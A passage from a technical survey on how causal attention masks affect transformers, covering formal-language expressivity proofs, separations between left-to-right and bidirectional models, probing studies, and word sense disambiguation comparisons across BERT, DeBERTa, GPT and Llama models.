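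A left-to-right transformer of this type can recognize the mirror-image language, the strings whose first letter other than b is an a, because "Earlier (a and not earlier c)" defines it. The transformer can therefore keep track of what came first but not of what came most recently. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, explain this asymmetry by noting that the model can add keys and values to its KV cache but can never remove any, so its memory does not return to an earlier state.

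The difficulty also appears in a single attention head. In the first layer, all a's in a string have the same key and so receive the same weight. If a head at the end marker attends evenly to every letter except b, it computes the fraction of those letters that are a's. That fraction is one third for "cca", which belongs to the language, and two thirds for "aac", which doesn't.

### Finding the most recent match

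Hard attention with ties broken to the right solves the problem in one step. A head at the end marker gives every letter other than b the same top score, selects the rightmost and checks whether it is an a. The logic expresses this as "b since a". Neither the head nor the formula uses later positions, so a causal mask alone doesn't make the language unrecognizable. Soft attention in Li and Cotterell's setting lacks a way to pick out the most recent of several equal candidates.

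Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Hard Attention*, confirmed that the direction of the tie-break determines which languages hard attention can recognise. Hard attention that takes the leftmost candidate recognises the same languages as soft attention, those definable with "earlier" alone. They connect this result to a known weakness of trained transformers on the flip-flop task, where the model has to recall the symbol that followed the latest "write" instruction. The language above has the same structure if a and c are read as values that overwrite each other and b as an instruction to leave the value alone.

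Position encodings can supply the missing tie-break. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) adds to each attention score a small term that grows with the position, so the latest of several equal candidates gets the highest score. Jerad and colleagues suggest that this is partly why encodings that favour recent tokens, such as ALiBi, work well in practice. The added term needs more distinct values as strings get longer, and a fixed number of bits can represent only so many. Li and Cotterell proved that, at fixed precision, a position encoding adds statements about positions alone to the logic, such as "this position is even". They leave open which statements common encodings add.

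What a transformer can express depends heavily on the assumptions made about its numbers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* notes that unlimited precision can make transformers significantly more powerful, though many researchers consider it unrealistic. A common compromise, it adds, lets the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) points out that even with a fixed number of bits, the result depends on the order of addition. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small number format that has no 9 and rounds it to 8, so that (1 + 4) + 5 is 10 but 1 + (4 + 5) is 8.

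Such rounding can carry information about order. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, analysed soft attention that adds its terms strictly from left to right in floating-point arithmetic. A small term can be rounded away in the softmax's denominator but still change the numerator, which gives a head forms of memory that earlier analyses had excluded. They proved that these transformers recognise only star-free languages. They also proved that, under an assumption about the connections between layers that they call free wiring, these transformers recognise every star-free language, including the a-b-c language. Li and Cotterell's limit therefore depends on the model of arithmetic as well as the causal mask, and it may not hold for every way of running the same network.

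### How a mask reveals word order

So far the mask has figured as a restriction, but it also supplies information. Suppose a transformer has neither a mask nor position encodings. Each attention output is then a sum over all tokens, and rearranging the tokens only rearranges the terms. In "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", the hidden states at "bites" are the same at every layer, while those at "dog" and "man" trade places. An end marker gets the same hidden state in both sentences too, so any verdict there is the same. (This assumes that the order of addition has no effect. Ahvonen and colleagues ensure that by always adding numbers from smallest to largest.)

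A causal mask breaks the symmetry. At "bites", the model can attend to "dog" in one sentence and to "man" in the other, so the hidden states can differ from the first layer onward.

Bidirectional models such as BERT usually get order information from position encodings, but these cannot always replace a mask. Yang and colleagues consider the language of strings in which all the a's come before all the b's. A transformer with a strict causal mask can recognize this language, because the formula "not earlier (a and earlier b)" defines it. A transformer with no mask cannot recognize it if its position encodings take only finitely many values. In a long enough string, two positions must then have the same encoding, and swapping an a at one with a b at the other can take the string out of the language without changing the transformer's output.

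Without position encodings, the idealised transformers compare as follows on three simple languages. The last three rows all have a strict causal mask.

| Transformer | Contains an a | First letter other than b is an a | Last letter other than b is an a |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, soft attention, fixed precision | yes | no | no |
| Soft attention, fixed precision, order of addition irrelevant | yes | yes | no |
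| Soft attention, floating-point addition from left to right | yes | yes | yes, given free wiring |
| Hard attention, ties broken to the right | yes | yes | yes |

The strings "ac" and "ca" account for both failures in the first row. They contain the same letters, so a transformer with no information about order has to accept both or reject both.

Ordinary causal masks give a model somewhat less information than strict ones, because they let each position attend to itself. At the first position of "bb", attention averages over one b, and at the second it averages over two identical b's. The result is the same, so the hidden states at the two positions match at every layer, and the model cannot distinguish a string that starts with one b from one that starts with two. Li and Cotterell trained small transformers to recognise strings that begin with "bb". The best model with a strict mask reached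 100% accuracy, and the best with an ordinary mask reached 95.8%. The averages over all runs were 96.3% and 74.4%, respectively. A marker at the start of the text helps, because its share of the average falls with each additional b.

Ahvonen and colleagues developed a logic for encoder-decoder models with fixed precision and no position encodings. The logic can count, up to a fixed limit, the positions in the encoder's input where something holds, and it has the operator "earlier" for the decoder's own text. When such a model reads a string through its encoder and answers by generating a token, it recognises only star-free languages in which the order of the letters makes no difference. It can check that a string has exactly five a's, but not that its last letter is an a or that it has more a's than b's. The decoder's mask provides the order of the tokens the model has written, but not the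 order of the input, which the encoder never represented. They also proved that if such a model never stops writing, it eventually repeats a fixed sequence of tokens that are all different.

A bidirectional model can imitate a causal mask, but this may take more output space. In *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Svete and Sabharwal (2025) found that reproducing the mask exactly takes quadratically more for models that use unmasked attention to fill in placeholders. Their construction also relies on position encodings to find intermediate results.

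### Tasks that are easier without the mask

A bidirectional transformer can generate text by processing the whole text so far again for each new token. *ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) compares this procedure with ordinary left-to-right generation. Both predict the next token from the same preceding text, but the bidirectional transformer recomputes the hidden states of earlier tokens using later ones, while the left-to-right transformer keeps the old states. With a single layer, this does not change the prediction, because the prediction comes from the last position, which the mask never restricts.

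Ewer and colleagues proved that, with two or more layers, some left-to-right transformers compute functions that no bidirectional transformer reproduces on every input. This may be surprising, because a causal mask seems only to restrict a model. They also proved that, at the same depths, some bidirectional transformers compute functions that no left-to-right transformer with distinct encodings for the first two positions reproduces. Both proofs allow arbitrary vectors as inputs instead of a fixed vocabulary, and both concern exact equality. As the researchers acknowledge, the theorems leave open whether one kind can closely approximate the other.

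The Count3 task was devised to find a practical difference. Given positive integers $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the model has to count the ordered pairs $(i,j)$ for which $x_i+x_j+x_n$ is divisible by $n$, then give the remainder when that count is divided by $n$. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, the sum $x_i+x_j+2$ has to be divisible by 4. Only 1 with itself and 3 with itself work, so the answer is 2. Appending this 2 to the list makes the divisor 5. Six ordered pairs now work, each made of the 1 and one of the three 2's, so the next answer is the remainder of 6 divided by 5, which is 1.

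Each new number changes the divisor, so results stored for the old list are of little use. For each new token, a left-to-right transformer does work proportional to $n$, while a bidirectional one recomputes the whole sequence and does work proportional to $n^2$. Ewer and colleagues showed that Count3 is feasible for the bidirectional transformer. They also showed, assuming a conjecture, that a left-to-right transformer with hidden states of fixed length needs a number of layers that grows in proportion to $n$. The conjecture is that any algorithm for Count3 needs either time of order $n^2$ after the last number arrives or memory of order $n$ for values that are useful only for that particular $n$. Their evidence is that the two best algorithms they know of satisfy it.

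Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a separation without relying on an unproven conjecture. Their task, sequential function composition, is a chain of look-ups in which each result is needed for the next. For example, a prompt might list a hotel for every combination of city and month, then a city for every traveller, and end with one traveller's name and a month. To find the hotel, the model has to look up the traveller's city and then the hotel for that city and month. The general task has $L$ look-ups, with the tables in reverse order of use and the details that select the entries at the end.

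Under a causal mask, the representations of the table entries cannot contain information about the traveller or the month, which come later in the prompt. The chain of look-ups therefore has to happen at the final positions, at roughly one look-up per layer, and a small transformer with $L+1$ layers can do this. Chen and colleagues proved that a transformer with only $L$ layers must be much larger, with a size that grows as a power of the prompt's length $n$ instead of a power of $\log n$.

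The number of layers a bidirectional transformer needs grows only with $\log L$. Every table entry can draw on the final details from the start, so the entry for a traveller can find the right hotel while other entries find their own next steps. Each entry points two steps ahead after one round, four steps after two rounds, and so on. The proof of left-to-right transformers' limits relies on the mask preventing earlier positions from receiving anything from later ones. A comparable proof for bidirectional transformers would settle questions about computer circuits that have been open for decades.

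The theorem rules out $L$-layer transformers only when the number of heads, times the length of each head's vectors, times the bits per number, is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, that threshold is about 1.06, whereas the product for an ordinary model is in the thousands. The separation holds for long enough prompts, but it rules out no model of a size that anyone uses. It also disappears if the model may write down intermediate results. Chen and colleagues proved that a one-layer left-to-right transformer can then solve the task in $L$ steps, because each result it writes becomes part of the earlier context for the next look-up.

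### From possible weights to trained models

A proof that suitable weights exist does not mean training will find them. One example is parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of b's. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have constructed soft-attention transformers that compute it, but that transformers do not learn it in practice.

Li and Cotterell tested how well their theorem predicts what transformers learn. They trained five-layer transformers that met their assumptions on strings of up to 40 letters, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500. At least one run reached 100% accuracy on each of the five languages that "earlier" can define, but no run did on the other seven. The best run reached 100% on the language of strings that begin with b but only 64.8% on the language of strings that end with b, even though a causal mask lets the end marker attend to the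 final b. An LSTM, an older kind of network that overwrites its memory as it reads, reached 100% on all twelve. The transformers used ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so even if rounding makes more languages possible, as Nowak and colleagues' result suggests, they did not learn to use it.

These theorems also set a stricter standard of success than most uses of a language model require. A transformer that is right on 90% of long strings, the best result for one of the seven languages, fails in the formal sense. The limits the theorems prove also depend on requiring the transformer to handle strings of every length. Any finite set of strings passes the automaton test, because an automaton for it never needs to return to a state. So some left-to-right transformer of Li and Cotterell's type correctly classifies every a-b-c string of at most 1,000 letters, though it may have to be very large.

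Henry and colleagues spell out the extra conditions needed for guarantees about learned models. They extended Li and Cotterell's setting to outputs at every position and proved that if two transformers of given sizes agree on all strings up to a critical length $C$, they agree on all strings. A model that fits enough training strings of sufficient length is therefore likely to be right on longer ones. When the training strings only just reach length $C$, the guarantee requires on the order of $s^C$ examples, where $s$ is the number of letters in the alphabet. The main result also assumes that the letters are random and that the learner picks at random among all weights that fit the data perfectly. These assumptions don't describe language models, which train on human writing by small adjustments to their weights and do not fit it perfectly.

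## Comparing existing models on word meaning

The theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right weights. To find out what trained models encode about words, many researchers have given the same test to existing models, usually comparing BERT or one of its relatives with a model from the GPT or Llama families.

### What the vector at one word contains about the others

Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, measured how much the hidden state at one word reveals about the other words in its sentence. They generated sentences with a fixed five-word structure, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge", and ran them through BERT, the first GPT, and ELMo, an older bidirectional network that is not a transformer. They trained a separate probe for each combination of word position and property. For example, one probe predicted whether the subject was animate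 from the hidden state at "questioned", and another predicted it from the hidden state at "judge".

The noun properties were number, gender and animacy. The verb properties were tense, whether the verb describes a change or a state ("found" or "observed"), and whether it can also be used without an object, as "melted" is in "the ice melted". Each probe was trained on 4,000 sentences and tested on 1,000 new ones.

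A probe could succeed without any context if the form of one word revealed a property of another. The verb form "questions", for example, reveals that its subject is singular. Klafka and Ettinger therefore used only past-tense verbs when they tested for number. As a control, they ran the same probes on GloVe, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector. These probes did well on the word that had the property and scored at chance on every other word, so when probes of contextual models succeeded on those other words, the information had to come from context.

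Probes on GPT's hidden states scored at chance at every position before the word in question. The causal mask guarantees this when the earlier words contain no clues, so the result is mainly a check that the sentences were well made. From the subject onwards, the probes recovered the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly, with a slight decline towards the end of the sentence. Oddly, though, the subject's animacy was harder to recover at the subject itself than at the verb and the object. The hidden state at a word was therefore not the best place to look for this property of the word, even though the property didn't depend on later context.

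BERT and ELMo carried information in both directions. At the opening "the", where GPT has the same hidden state in every sentence, BERT's hidden state encoded whether each noun was singular or plural. But in BERT, the subject's gender was almost perfectly recoverable at the subject and only about 75% recoverable at the other words. ELMo kept the subject's gender at the verb and the words after it, where BERT mostly dropped it. A model that can use a word evidently doesn't copy everything about it to every other position.

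GPT did surprisingly badly on the object. Even at the object noun, its hidden state contained less information about the object than about the subject several words earlier. Klafka and Ettinger suggest that a left-to-right architecture may favour earlier information over later information. Another possible explanation is the choice of layer. They probed the top layer and found the same pattern in the one below it. A left-to-right model computes its prediction of the next token in those layers, and the object's gender may not help much to predict what follows. Probing the middle layers could have helped decide between the two explanations.

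The patterns mostly survived when Klafka and Ettinger lengthened the sentences with phrases such as "who was hungry", so they were not just an effect of the words being adjacent. Overall, BERT resembled ELMo more than it resembled GPT, although BERT and GPT are both 12-layer transformers. Since BERT and ELMo also had different training objectives, access to context on both sides of a word is a plausible reason for the resemblance. Klafka and Ettinger decline to draw strong causal conclusions from it, and three models are too few to support them.

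Researchers have since reused the sentences to test whether information about number or animacy passes from one word's representation to another's in Llama. This doesn't test word meaning directly. If the hidden state at "draw" encodes that the verb's object is inanimate, it contains some of the information needed to determine the verb's sense, but the probes don't show whether the model determines it.

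### Choosing among dictionary definitions

Word sense disambiguation is a more direct test, in which the system must pick the right sense of a word in a sentence from a list of dictionary senses. The list usually comes from WordNet, a lexical database with very fine distinctions between senses. The usual training data is SemCor, a collection in which people labelled 226,036 words with WordNet senses.

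*Are Decoder-Only Language Models Better than Encoder-Only Language Models* (Qorib, Moon and Ng, 2024) uses this test and WiC to compare three left-to-right models with DeBERTa-V3-Large, a bidirectional model with about a thirtieth as many parameters as the largest Llama tested. Qorib and colleagues count GPT-4 as left-to-right because it was trained on next-token prediction and its predecessors were left-to-right, though OpenAI has not disclosed its architecture. In the table, "fine-tuned" means further trained on the task, and "four examples" means that the prompt contained four solved cases.

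| Model | Parameters | Setting | Sense disambiguation | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-V3-Large | 0.4 billion | fine-tuned | 81.0 | 74.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | fine-tuned | 79.1 | 74.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | fine-tuned | 78.0 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | four examples | 77.9 | 71.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | four examples | 65.1 | 54.9 |

The small bidirectional model scored highest on both tests. Its lead over the fine-tuned Llama on WiC, 0.3 points or about four of the 1,400 sentence pairs, is negligible. Its lead on sense disambiguation, 1.9 points on 7,253 words, is harder to attribute to chance.

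The two kinds of model produced their answers at different positions, so the result does not by itself show that a word needs its later context. DeBERTa received the sentence with a description of one candidate sense, and a classifier used the hidden state at the ambiguous word to estimate whether that sense fitted. The procedure repeated this for each candidate and chose the most probable. Llama received a prompt with the word, a numbered list of definitions and then the sentence, and its answer was the number with the highest probability as the next token.

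The model produces that number after the whole sentence, so the hidden state behind it can draw on every word, and the mask doesn't rule out a score of 100%. The mask could still lower the score indirectly, through keys and values that the model computed before it reached the deciding words. The experiment can't detect this effect because too much else differs between the models.

DeBERTa judged one candidate at a time, while Llama chose from a list. DeBERTa had also trained on a different task, spotting tokens that another network had replaced. To save memory, the researchers compressed the weights of Llama and Mistral to 4 bits and fine-tuned only a small set of added weights. Such differences can have a large effect on scores. When Qorib and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Mistral already trained to follow instructions, it scored 65.2 instead of 78.0. Both versions had the same mask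 and number of parameters, and the 12.8-point difference is more than six times DeBERTa's lead over Llama.

Qorib and colleagues also tested Flan-T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model with 3 billion parameters, as further evidence that an encoder helps. Without any examples, Flan-T5 scored 71.0 and Llama scored 63.7. After fine-tuning, they scored 79.3 and 79.1. Because fine-tuning nearly closed the gap, Flan-T5's initial advantage was probably due in large part to familiarity with the form of the question, which it could have gained from its instruction training. The researchers themselves say that their work is "not meant as a study on neural network architecture".

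### Newer models, and the effect of the labels

A year later, *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4o performed about as well as ConSeC, a specialised system built around a bidirectional encoder. The researchers gave 16 language models a sentence followed by WordNet definitions and asked each model to repeat the right one. They used a corrected version of the test collection from the earlier comparison. GPT-4o scored 82.3 with no examples and 83.2 with a few, while ConSeC scored 83.0. The difference was not statistically significant.

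GPT-4o and ConSeC made different mistakes. On a subset of hard cases, GPT-4o scored 45.6, while most of the specialised systems scored zero. The subset consists of cases that the specialised systems had all got wrong, so the gap overstates GPT-4o's advantage. ConSeC did better than GPT-4o on the remaining cases. The new collection of news sentences that Meconi and colleagues labelled themselves is a fairer test, and GPT-4o scored 84.3 on it, beating ConSeC.

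GPT-4o still trailed a human expert, scoring 82.5 to the expert's 91.25 on a random sample of 400 cases. In one error, about a stranger who "started to cross the street", GPT-4o chose the sense of "start" that means to jump in surprise. The deciding words, "to cross", come after the verb, but GPT-4o had the entire sentence before it answered.

Smaller left-to-right models have also outperformed the specialised systems after fine-tuning. In *Exploring the Word Sense Disambiguation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Basile, Siciliani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the task, and it scored about 86.5 on English. Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, reports that it beat every other model in that evaluation, including the previous best systems. The test was constructed differently, so the score isn't directly comparable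 with DeBERTa's 81.0, but it gives little reason to think that a causal mask severely limits performance on the task.

By September 2026 the gap had become large. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) compared 57 language models with the specialised systems. On the labels that Meconi and colleagues used, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.1, while SANDWiCH, the strongest encoder-based system, scored 86.1.

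How large the gap is, and even which side leads, depends on the answer key. Philippov and colleagues had three professional lexicographers review 363 suspicious labels, and changed a label when at least two of them agreed on another sense. They then marked the same answers with three versions of the key:

| System | Original labels | First correction (2022) | Second correction (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
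| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |

SANDWiCH is ahead of both language models on the original labels, which Qorib and colleagues used, but about ten points behind on the newest ones. The last column probably favours the language models somewhat, because the lexicographers saw a label only if versions of GPT-5.5 had disagreed with it, so every change moved the key towards a reading that some language model had chosen. Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained about as much from the second correction as GPT-5.5 did, so the improvement is not limited to the model used to select the cases. In any case, SANDWiCH's lead of 1.9 points on the original labels is small enough that a better answer key can easily reverse it.

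Training labels matter as much. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all of SemCor, and the new labels differed from the originals for 21% of the words. They then retrained ConSeC on the new labels and changed nothing else, so it had the same encoder and the same access to both sides of each word. On the 2022 labels, which were not relabelled, its score rose from 82.3 to 87.6. This closed more than half of its gap with Gemini. Much of the bidirectional systems' apparent weakness came from their training data.

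One of the corrected cases shows a left-to-right model handling later context. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", the word "study" could mean an investigation or the document that describes it. The lexicographers chose the document, partly because the next sentence calls it "the report". The three leading language models chose it too. They received the target sentence with the five sentences before it and the one after it, so the clue was there when they answered. (They may have managed without it, since "focuses on" fits a document well enough.)

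Scores above 90% show that a model with a causal mask can disambiguate word senses very well when it answers after the text. They are much weaker evidence about how the models use later context. Always choosing the most common sense already scores 61.6% on the newest labels, and the preceding context is enough to identify the sense of many of the remaining words. An overall score combines all of these with the words whose sense depends on later context.

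### Looking for the sense at the word itself

Marques and colleagues also point out that this whole line of work examines whether a model's output is correct, not how its internal representations are organised. To learn whether the hidden state at "bank" distinguishes the word's senses, researchers have to inspect that hidden state directly.

Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, tested how well BERT, DeBERTa and two other bidirectional models distinguish word senses without fine-tuning. For each sense of a word, they averaged the word's hidden states across sentences labelled with that sense to get a typical vector, or centroid. For a new sentence, the method picks the sense whose centroid is closest in direction to the word's hidden state. Unlike a probe with its own weights, this method can only succeed if the senses are already separated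 in the model's vector space.

On SemCor, the smaller version of BERT scored 46.7 in its first layer and 69.2 in its tenth. We would expect this rise if context gradually separates the senses. DeBERTa's base version scored highest in its middle layers, with 71.1 at layers 7 and 8, and fell to 55.2 at its last layer. Looking only at the last layer would therefore make DeBERTa seem much worse than BERT at telling senses apart, although it is slightly better at its best layer.

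Teglia and colleagues attribute the peak's location to the training objective. BERT and RoBERTa, trained with masked language modelling, peak near the top layer, while models trained to detect replaced tokens peak lower down. All of these models can use context on both sides of a word at every layer. The same model's score can therefore differ by 16 points between layers with no change in its attention mask. If a comparison between kinds of model fixes the layer in advance, it may be measuring where the information is instead of how much of it there is.

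Accuracy also depends on the position from which the vector is taken. Philippov and colleagues built a bidirectional system that compares a word's vector with vectors for the candidate definitions. When they replaced the vector at the target word with one for the whole sentence, accuracy fell by about nine points. Choosing a position is harder with a left-to-right model, because the hidden state at the word lacks the later context and the hidden state at the end is also used for many other purposes.

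Teglia and colleagues also repeated their test with the *Oxford Dictionary of English* and its example sentences. DeBERTa's score at layer 7 rose from 71.1 to 90.5. The model was the same, so neither score alone is a measure of how well it encodes word senses. They didn't test a left-to-right model, so it is unclear how one would have scored under the same conditions.

### "Must" and "may" in both kinds of model

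Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, applied the centroid method to both kinds of model, taking each model's representation at the ambiguous word. This makes their study the closest test of the argument among these comparisons. They chose "must" and "may", which can express obligation, permission or ability (root senses) or a conclusion about what is likely (the epistemic sense).

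The study takes up an earlier hypothesis that sequences such as "must be" and "may have" help to reveal the modal's sense. Only a bidirectional model can use these sequences when it encodes the modal, because the second word comes after it.

The study's larger models were RoBERTa, a retrained and improved BERT, and two left-to-right models, GPT-2 and Pythia. RoBERTa and GPT-2 are similar in size, with 110 and 124 million parameters, while Pythia has 6.9 billion. The researchers also tested small versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2, which two of them had trained from scratch with other colleagues for an earlier study. These were trained on equal amounts of text, either Wikipedia or speech to children. For each occurrence of a modal, the researchers summed the hidden states from the last four layers and compared the sum with the centroids of the two senses.

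Accuracy on "must", in percent, was as follows. The last two columns give the small models trained on Wikipedia.

| Test sentences | RoBERTa | Pythia | GPT-2 | Small RoBERTa | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles | 90 | 50 | 44 | 77 | 76 |
| Single sentences from talk between mothers and young children | 86 | 60 | 42 | 89 | 74 |
| The same sentences after up to five earlier utterances | 94 | 78 | 73 | 91 | 63 |
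| Constructed sentences with the deciding words before "must" | 94 | 93 | 97 | 38 | 66 |

Among the larger models, as the argument predicts, RoBERTa is far ahead when the sentence stands alone but loses its advantage when the deciding words come first, as in the constructed sentences. Those sentences make a good control because everything from the modal onwards is identical in the two versions. One version mentions that trolls turn to stone in sunlight and continues "the wizard figures that the dwarfs must too"; in the other, a princess "declares" that they must. GPT-2 separates such pairs almost perfectly, so it can represent the two senses of "must" at the modal when the earlier context reveals them. Başar and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's steadier performance to its access to context on both sides.

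Their explanation, that the models lack the later words, is reasonable but can't account for the whole gap. The parliamentary and film sentences contain 637 epistemic uses of "must" and 417 root uses, so always answering "epistemic" would be right 60% of the time. Classification was 44% accurate with GPT-2's hidden states and 50% with Pythia's. A lack of later words can reduce a good classifier's accuracy to that 60% baseline, but not below it. With GPT-2, 99% of the root uses and 8% of the epistemic ones were classified correctly, because nearly every "must" was closer to the root centroid.

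Başar and colleagues connect this to the models' training text, where "must" probably has a root sense most of the time. In studies of written American English, the share is 84%. GPT-2 made the opposite error on "may", which is mostly epistemic in such text, getting 99% of the epistemic uses right but 26% of the root uses. On this account, a hidden state computed without the deciding words reflects the word's typical use. That fits the earlier calculation for "bank", except that a trained probe could have adjusted to the mix of senses in the test, while the centroid method does not.

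The small GPT-2 also has a causal mask, so at "must" it has access to exactly the same words as the large one, yet it reached 76% on the parliamentary and film sentences. The words up to and including "must" therefore contain enough information to reach at least 76%. The missing later words can explain at most 14 of the 46 points between RoBERTa and the large GPT-2. The other 32 must have some other cause, perhaps the way the large model's top layers arrange their vectors for predicting the next token.

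The two small Wikipedia models are also the best-matched pair in the study, with the same training text and 12.7 and 14.8 million parameters. They are one point apart on the parliamentary and film sentences, where the two models trained on speech to children both score 76%. On the isolated sentences from family conversations, the small RoBERTas lead the small GPT-2s on "must" by 15 points after training on Wikipedia and by 9 after training on speech to children. These leads grow to 28 and 17 points when the earlier utterances are available, whereas smaller leads would have supported the argument. The small models may be too weak to use a longer context. All of them did poorly on the constructed sentences, and the RoBERTas did worse than the GPT-2s.

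The labels add some uncertainty because those for the parliamentary and film sentences come from automatic rules based on paraphrases. The word after "must" also does not always show which meaning is intended. "We must be prepared for a long haul" is labelled as an obligation and "there must be a lower back injury as well" as a conclusion, although "be" follows "must" in both. Here the preceding words "we" and "there" already favour the right readings.

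### Differences that arrive together

DeBERTa beat a Llama model thirty times its size in 2024, and GPT-5.5 beat every encoder-based system on corrected labels in 2026. The masks did not change between these results, so the reversal suggests that the mask is not the main influence on the scores. Mostly, the left-to-right models changed in size and training. Among the openly available models that Philippov and colleagues tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.8 on the newest labels and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 93.4. The gap between these two left-to-right models is several times the gap between the best left-to-right model and the best bidirectional one.

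More comparisons of this kind would not help much. None of these studies includes a bidirectional model as large as GPT-5.5 and trained on as much text, so no one knows how well such a model would do. The small RoBERTa and GPT-2 match in size and training text but still differ in objective. Any advantage of RoBERTa at "must" could come from seeing the following word or from having learned a task that rewards a good representation of the current one. Comparing existing models cannot separate these explanations, because a left-to-right model has both a causal mask and next-token prediction. Separating them requires new training runs that change either the mask or the objective and keep the other fixed.

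## Training matched models with different objectives

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained one transformer design on three tasks. Each model had six layers and 512-dimensional hidden states, started from the same random weights and learned from the same English sentences. One model predicted the next token under a causal mask. Another predicted tokens that had been masked in its input, as BERT does. The third, an encoder-decoder, translated the sentences into German, and the researchers studied only its encoder, which has no causal mask.

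The sentences came from a collection of 5.8 million English–German pairs. Voita and colleagues repeated the experiments with English–French data, with smaller and larger collections, and with different starting weights, and found the same patterns each time.

They reasoned that the model uses a hidden state to produce the output at its own position, and that other positions draw on it through attention. Training should therefore preserve information that helps with either use and gradually lose the rest, so models trained to produce different outputs should preserve different information.

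### Estimating what a layer keeps of a word

Voita and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the hidden states at a layer and the words at the same positions, which measures how much information the states carry about the words. Mutual information is calculated from probabilities, which can't be estimated by counting how often each vector occurs with each word, because a vector of 512 continuous numbers almost never occurs twice. Earlier researchers had sorted each neuron's value into bins, which works for a dozen neurons but not for 512.

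Voita and colleagues grouped whole vectors instead. They took the 1,000 most frequent tokens and collected the hidden states for 5 million occurrences of them. At each layer, a clustering algorithm called k-means then divided the vectors into 10,000 groups of near neighbours. With $X$ for the token and $C$ for the number of the cluster that its hidden state falls into, the estimate is

$$I(X;C)=\sum_{x,c}p(x,c)\log_2\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)},$$

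where every probability is a simple frequency in the sample.

Suppose that the only tokens were "is" and "was", each equally common. If each cluster held occurrences of only one of them, the word could be identified from the cluster number, and the estimate would be 1 bit. If nine in ten occurrences in each cluster were of the same word, the estimate would be about 0.53 bits. If every cluster held an even mixture, it would be zero.

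A cluster number contains less information than the vector it stands for. K-means groups vectors by distance, so the clusters mostly reflect the properties that move vectors furthest apart. When the estimate falls from one layer to the next, the word's identity may still be in the vector but affect the distances less. The researchers also warn that such estimates are hard to make from finite samples. As a check, they took 100 words, found the hidden states closest to each occurrence, and counted how many belonged to the same word. The resulting curves looked much like the first ones.

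### Losing, rebuilding and keeping the word

In the left-to-right model, the hidden states lose information about the current word from layer to layer and gain information about the next word. Which hidden states lie close together also depends less and less on the word to the left and more on the word to the right, which the model can only predict because the causal mask hides it. Voita and colleagues found a similar pattern for syntax, using grammatical tags that specify what a word combines with on its left and on its right. The hidden states first gained information about the left-hand part of the tag, then lost it as they gained information about the right-hand part.

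The masked model also loses information about the current word at first, but regains it in the top two layers. The researchers call these two stages context encoding and token reconstruction. They are easiest to tell apart where the training procedure had replaced a word with a random one, as in the earlier example of "gasp" in place of "delicious". There, information about the input word falls with each layer, while information about the original word, which the model can get only from the context, rises. Reconstruction may also explain why names were slightly easier to find in BERT's second-highest layer than in its highest.

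The translation encoder also loses some information about the word's identity, but much less than the left-to-right model does. The decoder needs information about which words to translate, and the encoder does not have to turn its hidden states into predictions.

Voita and colleagues suggest that these patterns explain why masked language modelling had worked better than next-token prediction as pretraining for other tasks. The top layers of a left-to-right model retain less information about the current word and its earlier context, and they can only predict what follows. This explanation applies when a task uses the top layer's representations, because lower layers retain more of that information.

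### Comparing layers by canonical correlation

Two models may hold the same information in different coordinates, so comparing the first number in one vector with the first number in the other is pointless. Canonical correlation analysis gets around this. Voita and colleagues ran pairs of models on the same 5,000 sentences, which gave two vectors for each of more than 100,000 tokens. The method looks for a weighted sum of the coordinates in one model and a weighted sum in the other that correlate as strongly as possible over all the tokens:

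$$\rho_1=\max_{a,b}\operatorname{corr}\!\left(a\cdot h^{(1)},\,b\cdot h^{(2)}\right).$$

It then finds the best pair of sums uncorrelated with the ones already found, and so on. The researchers used a version that averages these correlations, giving more weight to the directions that account for more of the original vectors. The result is 1 if one set of vectors is a linear transformation of the other, and 0 if the two sets are uncorrelated.

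By this measure, models trained on different tasks differed far more than models trained on the same task from different starting weights. The translation encoder and the masked model were closer to each other than either was to the left-to-right model. Voita and colleagues give two possible reasons. Both models can use the whole sentence, and both have to focus on the current word to translate or restore it. The distances alone can't show which reason matters more.

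The same method can compare neighbouring layers of one model. In the translation encoder, each layer changed the hidden states less than the one before. The changes did not shrink steadily in the other two models, which fits the idea that these models first take in context and then convert it into a prediction.

### What the translation encoder separates

Neither the translation encoder nor the masked model uses an attention mask, so both can use context on either side of a word. Only the masked model loses information about a word and then rebuilds it, so access to both sides cannot explain this difference. It must come from the training task, including the placeholders and random words in the masked model's input.

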